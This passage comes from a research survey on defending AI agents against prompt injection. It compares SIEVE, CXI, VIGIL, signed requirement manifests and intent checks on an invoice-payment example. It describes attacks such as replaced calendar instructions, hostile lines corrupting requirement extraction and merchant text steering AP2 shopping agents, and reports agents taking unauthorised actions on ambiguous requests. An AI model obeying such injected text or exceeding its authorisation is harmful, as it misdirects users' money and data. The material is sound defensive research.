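SIEVE reduces task completion far less than *SPA*'s flow check does, though the two used different models. IPIGuard, which restricts the agent to a graph of tool calls built in advance, allowed only 2.81 percent of the AgentLure attacks but completed 42.5 percent of tasks when there were no attacks. SIEVE's flexibility comes from its second layer, which handled more than half of the actions SIEVE checked. When the attacker knew the scoring rules and rewrote the hostile text once in response, attack success rose from 5.94 to 7.5 percent. A more persistent attacker might find more weaknesses in the model's judgement.

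All 19 successful attacks in the main AgentLure test worked because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user wanted the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event. The attacker changed the item to sending a budget file to an outsider, and SIEVE approved the action. The agent had no access to the original text, so there was nothing to compare the replacement with. Liang and colleagues conclude that such cases need an external trust anchor. A coworker's signature on the original event would be one, so signatures remain useful even though they can't trace influence within a model.

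### Requiring authority for every field

*SPA* and SIEVE both follow where a value came from. Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), Santos-Grueiro's system, goes further and requires a reason why each important field may have its value. It sorts the contents of a tool call and its context into five kinds:

| Kind | Meaning | Example for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted state (T) | Sources with authority | The clerk's request, the payment policy and the supplier records |
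| Writable context (W) | Anything an attacker could write or influence | The invoice and suppliers' emails |
| Typed release (D) | A value from W that trusted code has checked for one particular field | The supplier's name, for use only in `find_account` |
| Opaque data (O) | Text copied from W that has no authority | A line of the invoice quoted in a note to the auditor |
| Protected field (X) | A field that selects, authorises or changes an outside effect | The tool's name, the account and the amount |

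The main rule is that writable context can't set a protected field unless it goes through an authorised release:

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

A model may propose a value for release, but only trusted code can approve it. In the invoice system, that code could compare the supplier's name on the invoice with the name in the clerk's request. The released name would be valid only for the `supplier` field in step 2 and couldn't be used to change the amount or select another tool. Copying text never makes it trusted, so if another agent later reads the note to the auditor, the quoted line counts as writable context again.

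For each protected field, the gate needs a list of everything that may have influenced it. Everything on the list must be allowed to influence that field, and at least one item must authorise the actual value. If the list is missing, out of date or ambiguous, the gate refuses the call. It also refuses a call after software has repaired a protected field, unless someone produces new evidence for the repaired value.

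A company that runs an open model can control these influences directly. In the strictest version, the model writes each protected field in a separate run whose prompt contains only trusted state and releases valid for that field. Faster versions keep one prompt but stop the model from attending to untrusted text when it writes the field. This gives weaker evidence because untrusted text may have affected other parts of the model's internal state.

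With a hosted model such as GPT-5.5, the company can't see or change what happens inside the provider's system. It can use one call to read the untrusted text and extract typed facts, and assemble the protected fields separately, using trusted policy and approved releases. It can then show what it sent to each call, but not how the provider's system processed it.

Restricting fields is not enough when the tool interprets one of its arguments. For example, when a coding agent fixes a bug that an outsider reported, the patch has to depend on the bug report, so the gate can't require that only trusted text influenced it. CXI requires exact-effect authorisation in this case. An adapter works out what the patch would change, including the starting version of the repository, the file paths, and the old and new contents. A validator approves that change, and the gate then allows only that change.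 Applying the same patch to another version needs a new authorisation because the effect may be different.

The call itself also needs authority, because a hostile email might leave the payee and amount unchanged but lead the agent to pay twice. CXI requires a single-use permission for each call, like the credential for a frozen payload. An action manifest ties this permission to the exact call, its circumstances, the authorised effect, and the evidence about what influenced each field.

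Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with schema validation on 192 test cases. The system carried out an unauthorised action in every case with schema validation alone, and in none with CXI. Including the policy in the prompt is not a reliable substitute. When open models had to choose between authorised and unauthorised actions, they selected an unauthorised one in 196 of 300 attacks without the policy in the prompt, and in 67 with it.

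In 400 coding tasks on test repositories, the agents safely completed 231. The other 169 failed for several reasons:

- In 73 tasks, the software couldn't parse the model's output.
- In 61, it could parse the output, but the proposed change received no authorisation.
- In 35, an authorised change ran but didn't complete the task.

A further 720 AgentDojo episodes across six set-ups produced 199 safe completions. Only some of the set-ups used exact-effect authorisation, so 199 out of 720 is not CXI's completion rate. The set-ups that used it allowed 204 actions to run.

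Santos-Grueiro observed no escapes in either test, meaning that no protected field, effect or call reached a tool without the authority that the policy requires. The gate is built to block such actions, so this result mostly confirms that the software works as designed. The escape count excludes actions that a bad policy allows. For example, if the validator for supplier names only checks that a supplier is on the company's list, the email from Birch Office can still redirect the payment, and CXI will record the action as authorised. The count also excludes harm through a route that bypasses the gate or on a machine that an attacker controls.

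Writing these policies takes a lot of work. The evaluation covered 24 types of action with 149 fields, 85 of them protected. A first review of the policies found 18 problems, half of them serious, such as release rules that didn't specify a destination field. If the system's designer made these mistakes, a company writing its first policies will probably make some too. The work is manageable for a payment system with three tools, but much harder for a general assistant with hundreds.

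### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

A plan written before the agent reads anything can only handle surprises the planner foresaw. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this limitation with a benchmark of 959 attacks through tool descriptions, results and error messages. The benchmark has 496 tools, many with similar functions, and some calls fail at random, so the agent often has to try something else.

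The table shows their results with Qwen3-max. Under attack, they counted a task as completed only if the agent also avoided the attacker's action.

| | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.59% | 15.95% | 73.83% |
| CaMeL | 46.79% | 11.68% | 25.34% |
| VIGIL | 74.49% | 27.53% | 8.13% |

Without an attack, CaMeL completed about 33 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Task completion suffered most when the attacker returned false error messages with recovery instructions. CaMeL stopped all of these attacks but completed only 2 percent of the tasks, because its plan had no other way to continue.

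Most of CaMeL's security failures came from commands hidden in tool descriptions, which its planner reads before it writes the plan. These attacks succeeded 44.83 percent of the time. No attack succeeded when the hostile text was in ordinary data, such as an email. ACE's abstract planning is meant to prevent attacks through tool descriptions, but Lin and colleagues didn't test it.

Their own system, VIGIL, lets the agent change course but checks each path before committing to it:

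1. A model derives a rough outline and a set of limits from the user's request alone. A request to book travel, for example, might allow payments to merchants but not to individuals.
2. Another model rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, without commands or false urgency.
3. The agent explores several possible next steps without carrying them out.
4. A verifier checks whether each candidate stays within the limits and is necessary for the request.
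5. If a candidate fails, the agent goes back and tries another. If it passes, the agent can act on it, and VIGIL remembers the path for later tasks.

Ablation tests suggest that both the exploration and the verifier are necessary. Removing exploration reduced completion under attack from 27.53 to 9.07 percent but hardly changed attack success. Removing the verifier raised attack success from 8.13 to 45.05 percent.

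VIGIL can fall further behind the undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 40.82 percent of tasks without attacks, compared with 65.31 percent for the undefended agent and 30.84 percent for CaMeL. Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark themselves, and its random failures particularly disadvantage fixed plans. Their results are good evidence that fixed plans work poorly for unpredictable tasks, but they probably overstate how much such plans reduce completion of routine ones.

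The flexibility also makes the protection less certain. The sanitiser and the verifier are both language models, so a persuasive enough text might get past them, whereas no text can add a step to a plan that is already complete. VIGIL also derives its limits only from the original request, which Lin and colleagues recognise as a problem for open-ended tasks whose goals emerge along the way.

A fixed plan is still the better choice for paying invoice 4471. But an agent investigating why Aster Paper hasn't received its money may need to follow up on what it finds in emails and bank records, under checks like VIGIL's. If it then proposes a payment, freezing that payment is not enough, because the agent has already read text that an outsider could have written. The company should take the payee from its own records or from a person.

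## Checking the plan against what the user asked for

A plan can be wrong even when no outsider has written anything in the prompt, the provider's signature is valid, and the executor runs exactly what the planner wrote. For example, the planner may misread "1,200" and write a plan that pays 12,000 euros. To catch this, software has to compare the plan with the clerk's request, but the clerk supplied only the sentence, "Pay invoice 4471 from Aster Paper, 1,200 euros." A person or a program has to turn that sentence into requirements that code can check, and may get them wrong before anyone signs anything.

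*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates intent into three stages. The expressed intent is the request as the user stated it, the inferred intent is what a classifier takes the request to mean, and the authorised intent is the part of that meaning that existing permissions allow. A gateway then issues an intent certificate, a short-lived record of which kinds of action and which resources are permitted, and within what limits. For example, if a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the certificate allows one draft of at most 23.50 plus a small tolerance, so a call with 2350 fails.

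The certificate can't grant more than the existing permissions, even if the classifier is wrong. But it keeps the agent within the user's request only if it reflects that request accurately and the software judges each tool's effects correctly. In 306 trials with language models, the full system executed no unsafe action. It still accepted actions that went beyond the request at rates of 9 to 27 percent, though all of these remained drafts. Zhu and Wang say the main remaining problem is the precision of the certificates.

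### The amount as a predicate

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, write each requirement as a word-for-word quote from the request together with a predicate, which is a statement that code can evaluate as true or false. Their predicates can require a value to equal a number or not exceed it, limit a sum, and combine conditions with "and", "or", "not" and "if". In this form, the amount in the clerk's request becomes:

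```json
{
  "source_quote": "1,200 euros",
  "predicate": {"op": "eq", "variable": "amount_eur", "value": 1200}
}
```

The verifier replaces `amount_eur` with the amount in the plan and checks, without using a language model, whether it equals 1200. The payment can go ahead if the plan's amount is 1200, but an amount of 12000 fails the check and stops the payment.

If the predicate for a bill used `le`, which means "at most", the verifier would wrongly accept a payment of 1 euro. An upper limit is fine for a budget. The predicates also allow only whole numbers, so a company with bills of 1,200.50 euros would have to write every amount in cents.

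A model could also copy the quote correctly but write the wrong amount, 12000, in the predicate. The code checks that the quote appears in the request and that the predicate is well formed, but not whether the two mean the same thing. The verifier would then reject the correct payment and accept one for 12000.

Other requirements concern several steps at once. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks a whole plan against formal rules before the plan runs. One example rule requires the plan to confirm that a reservation has not been flown before cancelling it. The system adds a call log to the plan and uses Dafny, a program verifier, to check whether the rule holds on every path to completion. If any path skips the check, the system rejects the plan and names the rule that failed. The company could similarly require every `pay` to follow a lookup showing that the same invoice is unpaid.

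*VeriSafe Agent* (2025) applies predicates one action at a time to agents that operate phone apps. A request to book a table becomes conditions on the restaurant's name, the date, the time and whether a table is available, and the software re-evaluates each condition when the relevant value changes. Checking at each action suits values that don't exist when the planner writes the plan, such as Aster Paper's account number. A payment system can do this and also check the whole plan first, so that some failures are caught before any action is taken.

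### Signed requirements in an experiment

Chen and colleagues tested whether requirements survive when several agents share a task. An orchestrator reads the user's request and passes the requirements to two workers and a merger, which combines the workers' proposals into a final decision. The 48 synthetic tasks concerned IT access, finance approvals and new vendors. Each had two mandatory requirements, some preferences that competed with them, and a withdrawn draft rule as a distraction.

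In the signed version, the orchestrator's list of requirements, called a manifest, goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator writes a quote and a predicate for each requirement.
2. Code drops any item whose quote isn't in the request or whose predicate it can't parse.
3. Code adds a task identifier and a nonce, puts the manifest in canonical form and signs it.
4. Code verifies the signature when the manifest arrives, and the system stops if it is invalid.
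5. Code evaluates every predicate on the merger's decision. If one is false, the merger gets one chance to correct the decision, and after a second failure the system refuses to act.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It tested six ways of passing on and checking the requirements under each of five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs. An unsafe commit was a decision that went through despite violating one of the user's actual requirements. Across the three conditions with an attack, the rate of unsafe commits fell from 69.4 percent with ordinary JSON to 9.0 percent with signed manifests.

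The table shows the share of unsafe commits in each condition. The unsigned manifests went through the same predicate checks as the signed ones.

| Condition | Ordinary JSON | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Another model shortens the message, no attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Attacker changes a requirement on the way | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
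| Tool result falsely reports a revised requirement | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Tool result tells the merger that a requirement is optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The signature made a difference only when somebody changed the manifest on the way. Without it, the verifier faithfully enforced the forged requirement. In the other conditions, the whole improvement came from checking the decision against predicates. (The experiment used a message authentication code instead of a public-key signature, but a later replay with signatures gave the same verdicts.)

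The system became safer mainly by refusing to act. Without an attack, it decided correctly in 43.8 percent of runs with either JSON or signed manifests, but with signed manifests it refused in another 39.6 percent. When an attacker changed the manifest, it refused 97.9 percent of the time. A clerk in an accounts department could handle the refused payments if they were rare, but 40 percent would be far too many.

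The same runs allowed a comparison between the verifier and a language model, Qwen3-8B. In the two conditions with false tool results, the merger's first decision violated a requirement 61 times. The verifier caught 78.7 percent of these violations, while Qwen3-8B, given the same information, caught 59.0 percent. The model also wrongly flagged many more correct decisions. A stronger model might narrow the gap, but the verifier takes microseconds and costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to use a model for requirements that can be written as predicates.

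The verifier missed violations because the manifests were wrong. The orchestrator's items matched 85.1 percent of the real requirements, and it had listed preferences as mandatory in 54 of the 139 items that passed the filter. When the researchers supplied perfect manifests, no unsafe decision went through in any condition.

Two somewhat larger models gained less. With ordinary JSON and no attack, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe commits in 2.8 percent of runs and gemma-4-12b in 8.3 percent. Signed manifests raised these rates to 11.1 and 16.7 percent, because the verifier enforced badly extracted requirements. But when an attacker changed the requirements in transit, signing reduced unsafe commits from 83.3 and 100 percent to zero. Chen and colleagues tested no leading commercial model. If such models rarely lose requirements without an attack, the main reason to sign a manifest is protection against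 tampering.

### Corruption before the signature

The researchers then added one hostile line to the text that the orchestrator reads before it extracts the requirements. Depending on the version, the line withdrew a requirement, changed it or led the orchestrator to leave it out. Unsafe commits with signed manifests rose in all three models:

| Model | No attack | Hostile line | Hostile line, with extraction checks | Harmless requests refused by the checks |
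|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |

Every unsafe commit under this attack came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it. The quote filter didn't help because the hostile line was part of the text, so a quote of that line was genuine. A company should therefore extract requirements only from what the user wrote, and keep forwarded emails and documents out of that step.

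The last two columns refer to a set of checks that Chen and colleagues propose for the moment between extraction and signing:

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Provenance | A passage in the request supports each item |
| Origin | Items from forwarded text are not mandatory unless someone confirms them |
| Kind | An item is mandatory only if its passage contains a word such as "must" or "only", or the user confirms it |
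| Completeness | An item covers every sentence that contains such a word |
| Binding | Each exception refers to the rule it modifies |
| Confirmation | A person confirms items that allow irreversible or external effects |
| Abstention | The signer refuses if any check fails |
| Audit | The signed record includes the request's digest, the extractor's version and the results of the checks |

They applied all of these except confirmation and audit to the recorded runs. All 76 unsafe commits that the checks blocked under attack had failed the completeness check, and the result was the same without labels showing where the text came from.

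The refusal rates overstate how many correct decisions the checks prevented. The checks refused 34 harmless requests across the three models, but only 5 of these would have led to a correct decision without the checks. Another 16 would have ended in an unsafe commit, and 13 had already ended without a decision.

However, the success against the attack is a best case, because some of the phrases that the checks look for came from the attack texts themselves, and nobody tried to write an attack that avoids them. An attack that leaves the original sentence alone and gets the model to write a different number in the predicate would pass the checks.

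The checks also fit the clerk's request poorly. The request contains no "must" or "only", so the tested version would not sign the amount as a mandatory item. The untested confirmation step seems more useful for payments. Before signing, the gate could show the clerk "1,200 euros" next to the value 1200, and the supplier's name next to the selected supplier. There are few enough values for the clerk to check them properly.

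A similar problem can occur in AP2, the protocol for signed purchases. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to it. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than 50 dollars. The merchant's terms and price quote suggest that the purchase may need authorisation for up to 80 dollars, and the quote names no payee. The agent therefore sets a spending limit of 80 dollars and does not restrict who receives the money. The user sees an explanation about headroom at checkout and approves. The merchant later charges 80 dollars, and every signature and limit check passes.

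This attack needs several failures at once. After a change to its prompt, the part of the agent that should have raised an alarm had become more lenient, and the user had to accept the explanation. The researchers also ran the attack on their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. But the protocol's checks worked as specified, since they enforce only the limits in the signed mandate.

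Aviv and colleagues recommend allowing a merchant's text to state a price but never to raise the user's limit. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and whether the payee is unrestricted, and it should reject any maximum above the user's own. To make that comparison, the system has to record the user's 50-dollar limit before the agent reads anything from the merchant.

### Wishes that the request leaves out

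A purchase can differ from what the user wanted even when the extraction is complete. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested how a merchant's product descriptions influence AP2's sample shopping agent, which uses Google's small Flash-Lite models. The descriptions led the agent to fetch another user's payment details in 90 percent of trials and to put something other than the displayed offer into the signed cart in 56 percent.

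In a third attack, the description made a false factual claim, for example that the cheaper product was no longer available, but gave no instruction. The agent chose a more expensive product in 73.3 percent of trials. Across seventeen Google models, the rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 percent. It was 41.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or declined to recommend the expensive product. A model can resist this attack, but designers of a payment protocol can't assume that every agent uses such a model.

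Louck and colleagues built a defence that doesn't depend on the model. It stops the first attack by removing the agent's ability to name a different user when it requests payment details. For the second, it stores a copy of the listing and checks the cart's products, prices, total and payee against that copy. In their tests, these checks rejected every type of altered cart and produced no false alarms.

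But all 68 carts checked from the third attack passed the comparisons. This was correct, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. The user probably wanted the cheapest product that met the request but hadn't said so, so the cart violated no stated requirement.

The defence therefore asks the user for confirmation whenever a cart costs more than the cheapest matching product. This flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 harmless purchases where the more expensive product was right and the user had given no budget, but none of the 8 where the user had given one. A stated budget gives the code an explicit limit to check, but it has to be fairly tight because the rule treats it as permission to spend that much.

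The clerk's request is more precise than most shopping requests, but it leaves things out. For example, the clerk probably wouldn't want to pay if the paper had never arrived. The company can make it a standing rule that `pay` requires a delivery record. It can't anticipate every such wish, but it can write rules for the common ones.

### Models that judge or write the call

Where nobody has written predicates, a language model can judge whether a plan fits the request. *IntentGuard* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan after the agent has decided on it. Its judging model only reads that plan, whereas Gong and Deng had an isolated planner write a second one for comparison. For each step, the judging model receives the user's request, the server's name, the chosen tool with its description, and the arguments. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or the descriptions of other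 tools, which may contain hostile text.

The judging model first checks whether the tool suits the request. It then labels each argument as stated by the user, a default value of the tool, or illegitimate. The plan passes only if every step uses a suitable tool and has no illegitimate arguments.

The researchers tested this method on plans that seven agent models had written after reading manipulated tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8B as the judging model, the method classified 96 to 99.5 percent of the plans correctly, depending on the agent model. It was 8.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method on each of the seven datasets. Each check took about 7 seconds, which is slow for a chat but acceptable for processing an invoice.

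The invoice plan would probably fail this check even though it is correct. The clerk supplied the invoice number and the amount, but the account number comes from an earlier step, so it counts as neither the user's words nor a default. SIEVE's graph has a separate category for such values, and IntentGuard would need one too. The check also examines each step separately, so it could accept a plan that pays the same invoice twice. It still takes the chosen tool's description as input, so a malicious description could influence the judgement.

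*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and doesn't let the planner call tools itself. For each step, the planner submits a short contract with a goal, a word-for-word quote from the user and limits on the step. Code checks the quote, then a smaller trusted model compares the goal with the user's messages and writes the tool call. "Trusted" means the researchers assume the model tries to follow the user, though it may still make mistakes.

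One test added a harmless extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message, so the planner tried to do work the user had not asked for. With contracts, the agents completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs. When the trusted model instead reviewed commands the planner wrote, they completed it in 16 of 30. The agents did not do the extra work in either arrangement. More runs succeeded with contracts because a model that writes the call can do the authorised part and leave out the rest, while a reviewer can only approve or refuse a whole command.

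Contracts did not reduce unauthorised actions. The researchers gave the agents 96 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel the user's jobs within a range of ticket numbers. The table shows the results after the researchers explained some unclear terms in the prompts.

| Arrangement | Completed safely | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, with its own tools | 21 of 96 | 14 of 96 |
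| Reviewer sees the user's messages and the command | 32 of 96 | 25 of 96 |
| Reviewer also sees the planner's goal and quote | 19 of 96 | 18 of 96 |
| Trusted model writes the call | 35 of 96 | 29 of 96 |

The arrangements differed mainly in how often they acted. Under every arrangement, 40 to 49 percent of the runs that changed anything changed something they shouldn't have. The planner chose the wrong objects, and the trusted model couldn't detect this because it had access to the user's request but not to the system the request referred to. Telling the trusted model to decline when unsure didn't help (30 unauthorised actions instead of 29). This mistake never occurred under any arrangement when the request named an exact identifier.

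For the accounts department, "pay invoice 4471" is therefore a much safer request than "pay our outstanding invoices from Aster Paper". For the second, the gate needs access to the invoice records to list the unpaid invoices itself and compare them with the plan. The contracts do help an auditor, because the planner had named all 181 changed objects beforehand, including the wrong ones. But a run took a median of about 210 seconds, compared with 25 for the planner alone. The experiment also included only one pair of models and no deceptive planner, so the results don't show how contracts would perform under attack.

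### Whether anyone can verify intent

In early 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, a standard that ties an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, accept that its cryptography is sound but object to its name. They argue that people use "verified" for two different questions. The first is whether an action stays within a budget or uses only permitted tools, which has a definite answer that software can confirm afterwards. The second is whether the action is what the user really wanted, which has no definite answer because nobody can observe what the user had in mind. Even later feedback is unreliable, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. In their view, software can only estimate intent, and calling the estimate "verified" may mislead users, auditors and regulators.

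One can reply that a check only needs to compare the plan with the request. Zhu and Wang define intent as the enforceable content of the request and say that a certificate doesn't prove what the user was thinking. If the clerk asks for a payment of 1,200 euros, code can establish with certainty that the plan pays that amount. Bhatia and Neuman agree with this much, and propose that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an estimate, labelled as uncertain, of whether the action matches the user's intent.

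This seems the right way to report the results, although the claim that intent has no ground truth is a little too strong for simple requests. If the clerk says immediately that 12,000 euros is wrong, there isn't much room for doubt. A pass also means less than it appears to when a model wrote the predicate, so the result should state which requirements the code checked and where they came from. For the invoice, this could look as follows:

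| Question | Basis | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan pay exactly 1,200 euros? | The clerk's request | Pass or fail |
| Does the account belong to Aster Paper? | The request and the supplier records | Pass or fail, once step 2 has run |
| Does the plan pay invoice 4471 exactly once? | The request and the payment records | Pass or fail |
| Do these requirements cover everything the clerk asked for? | A model's judgement | Estimate, unless the clerk confirms the list |
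| Would the clerk want to wait for some other reason? | Nothing in the request | Estimate |

The system still has to use the estimate to decide whether to act, ask or refuse. Bhatia and Neuman want the required confidence to depend mainly on whether the action can be undone. They also point out that a company has no good data for setting this threshold, because approval rates show what users tolerated rather than what they wanted. If the threshold is too high, the system asks so often that people start approving without reading. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so a sensible rule is that a low estimate can trigger a question to the clerk, but a high one can never override a failed exact check.

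Software should also run as many checks as it can before the first irreversible step, because a refusal after that step can harm the user. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat and then sends the tenant's documents to the letting agency. The agency's agent demands far more data than the tenant had allowed, so a security check stops the process, and the tenant loses the deposit. Blocking the transfer was right, but the tenant had no chance to negotiate or decide whether to share the data. In the invoice plan, the irreversible step comes last, so a refusal at any earlier point causes only a delay.
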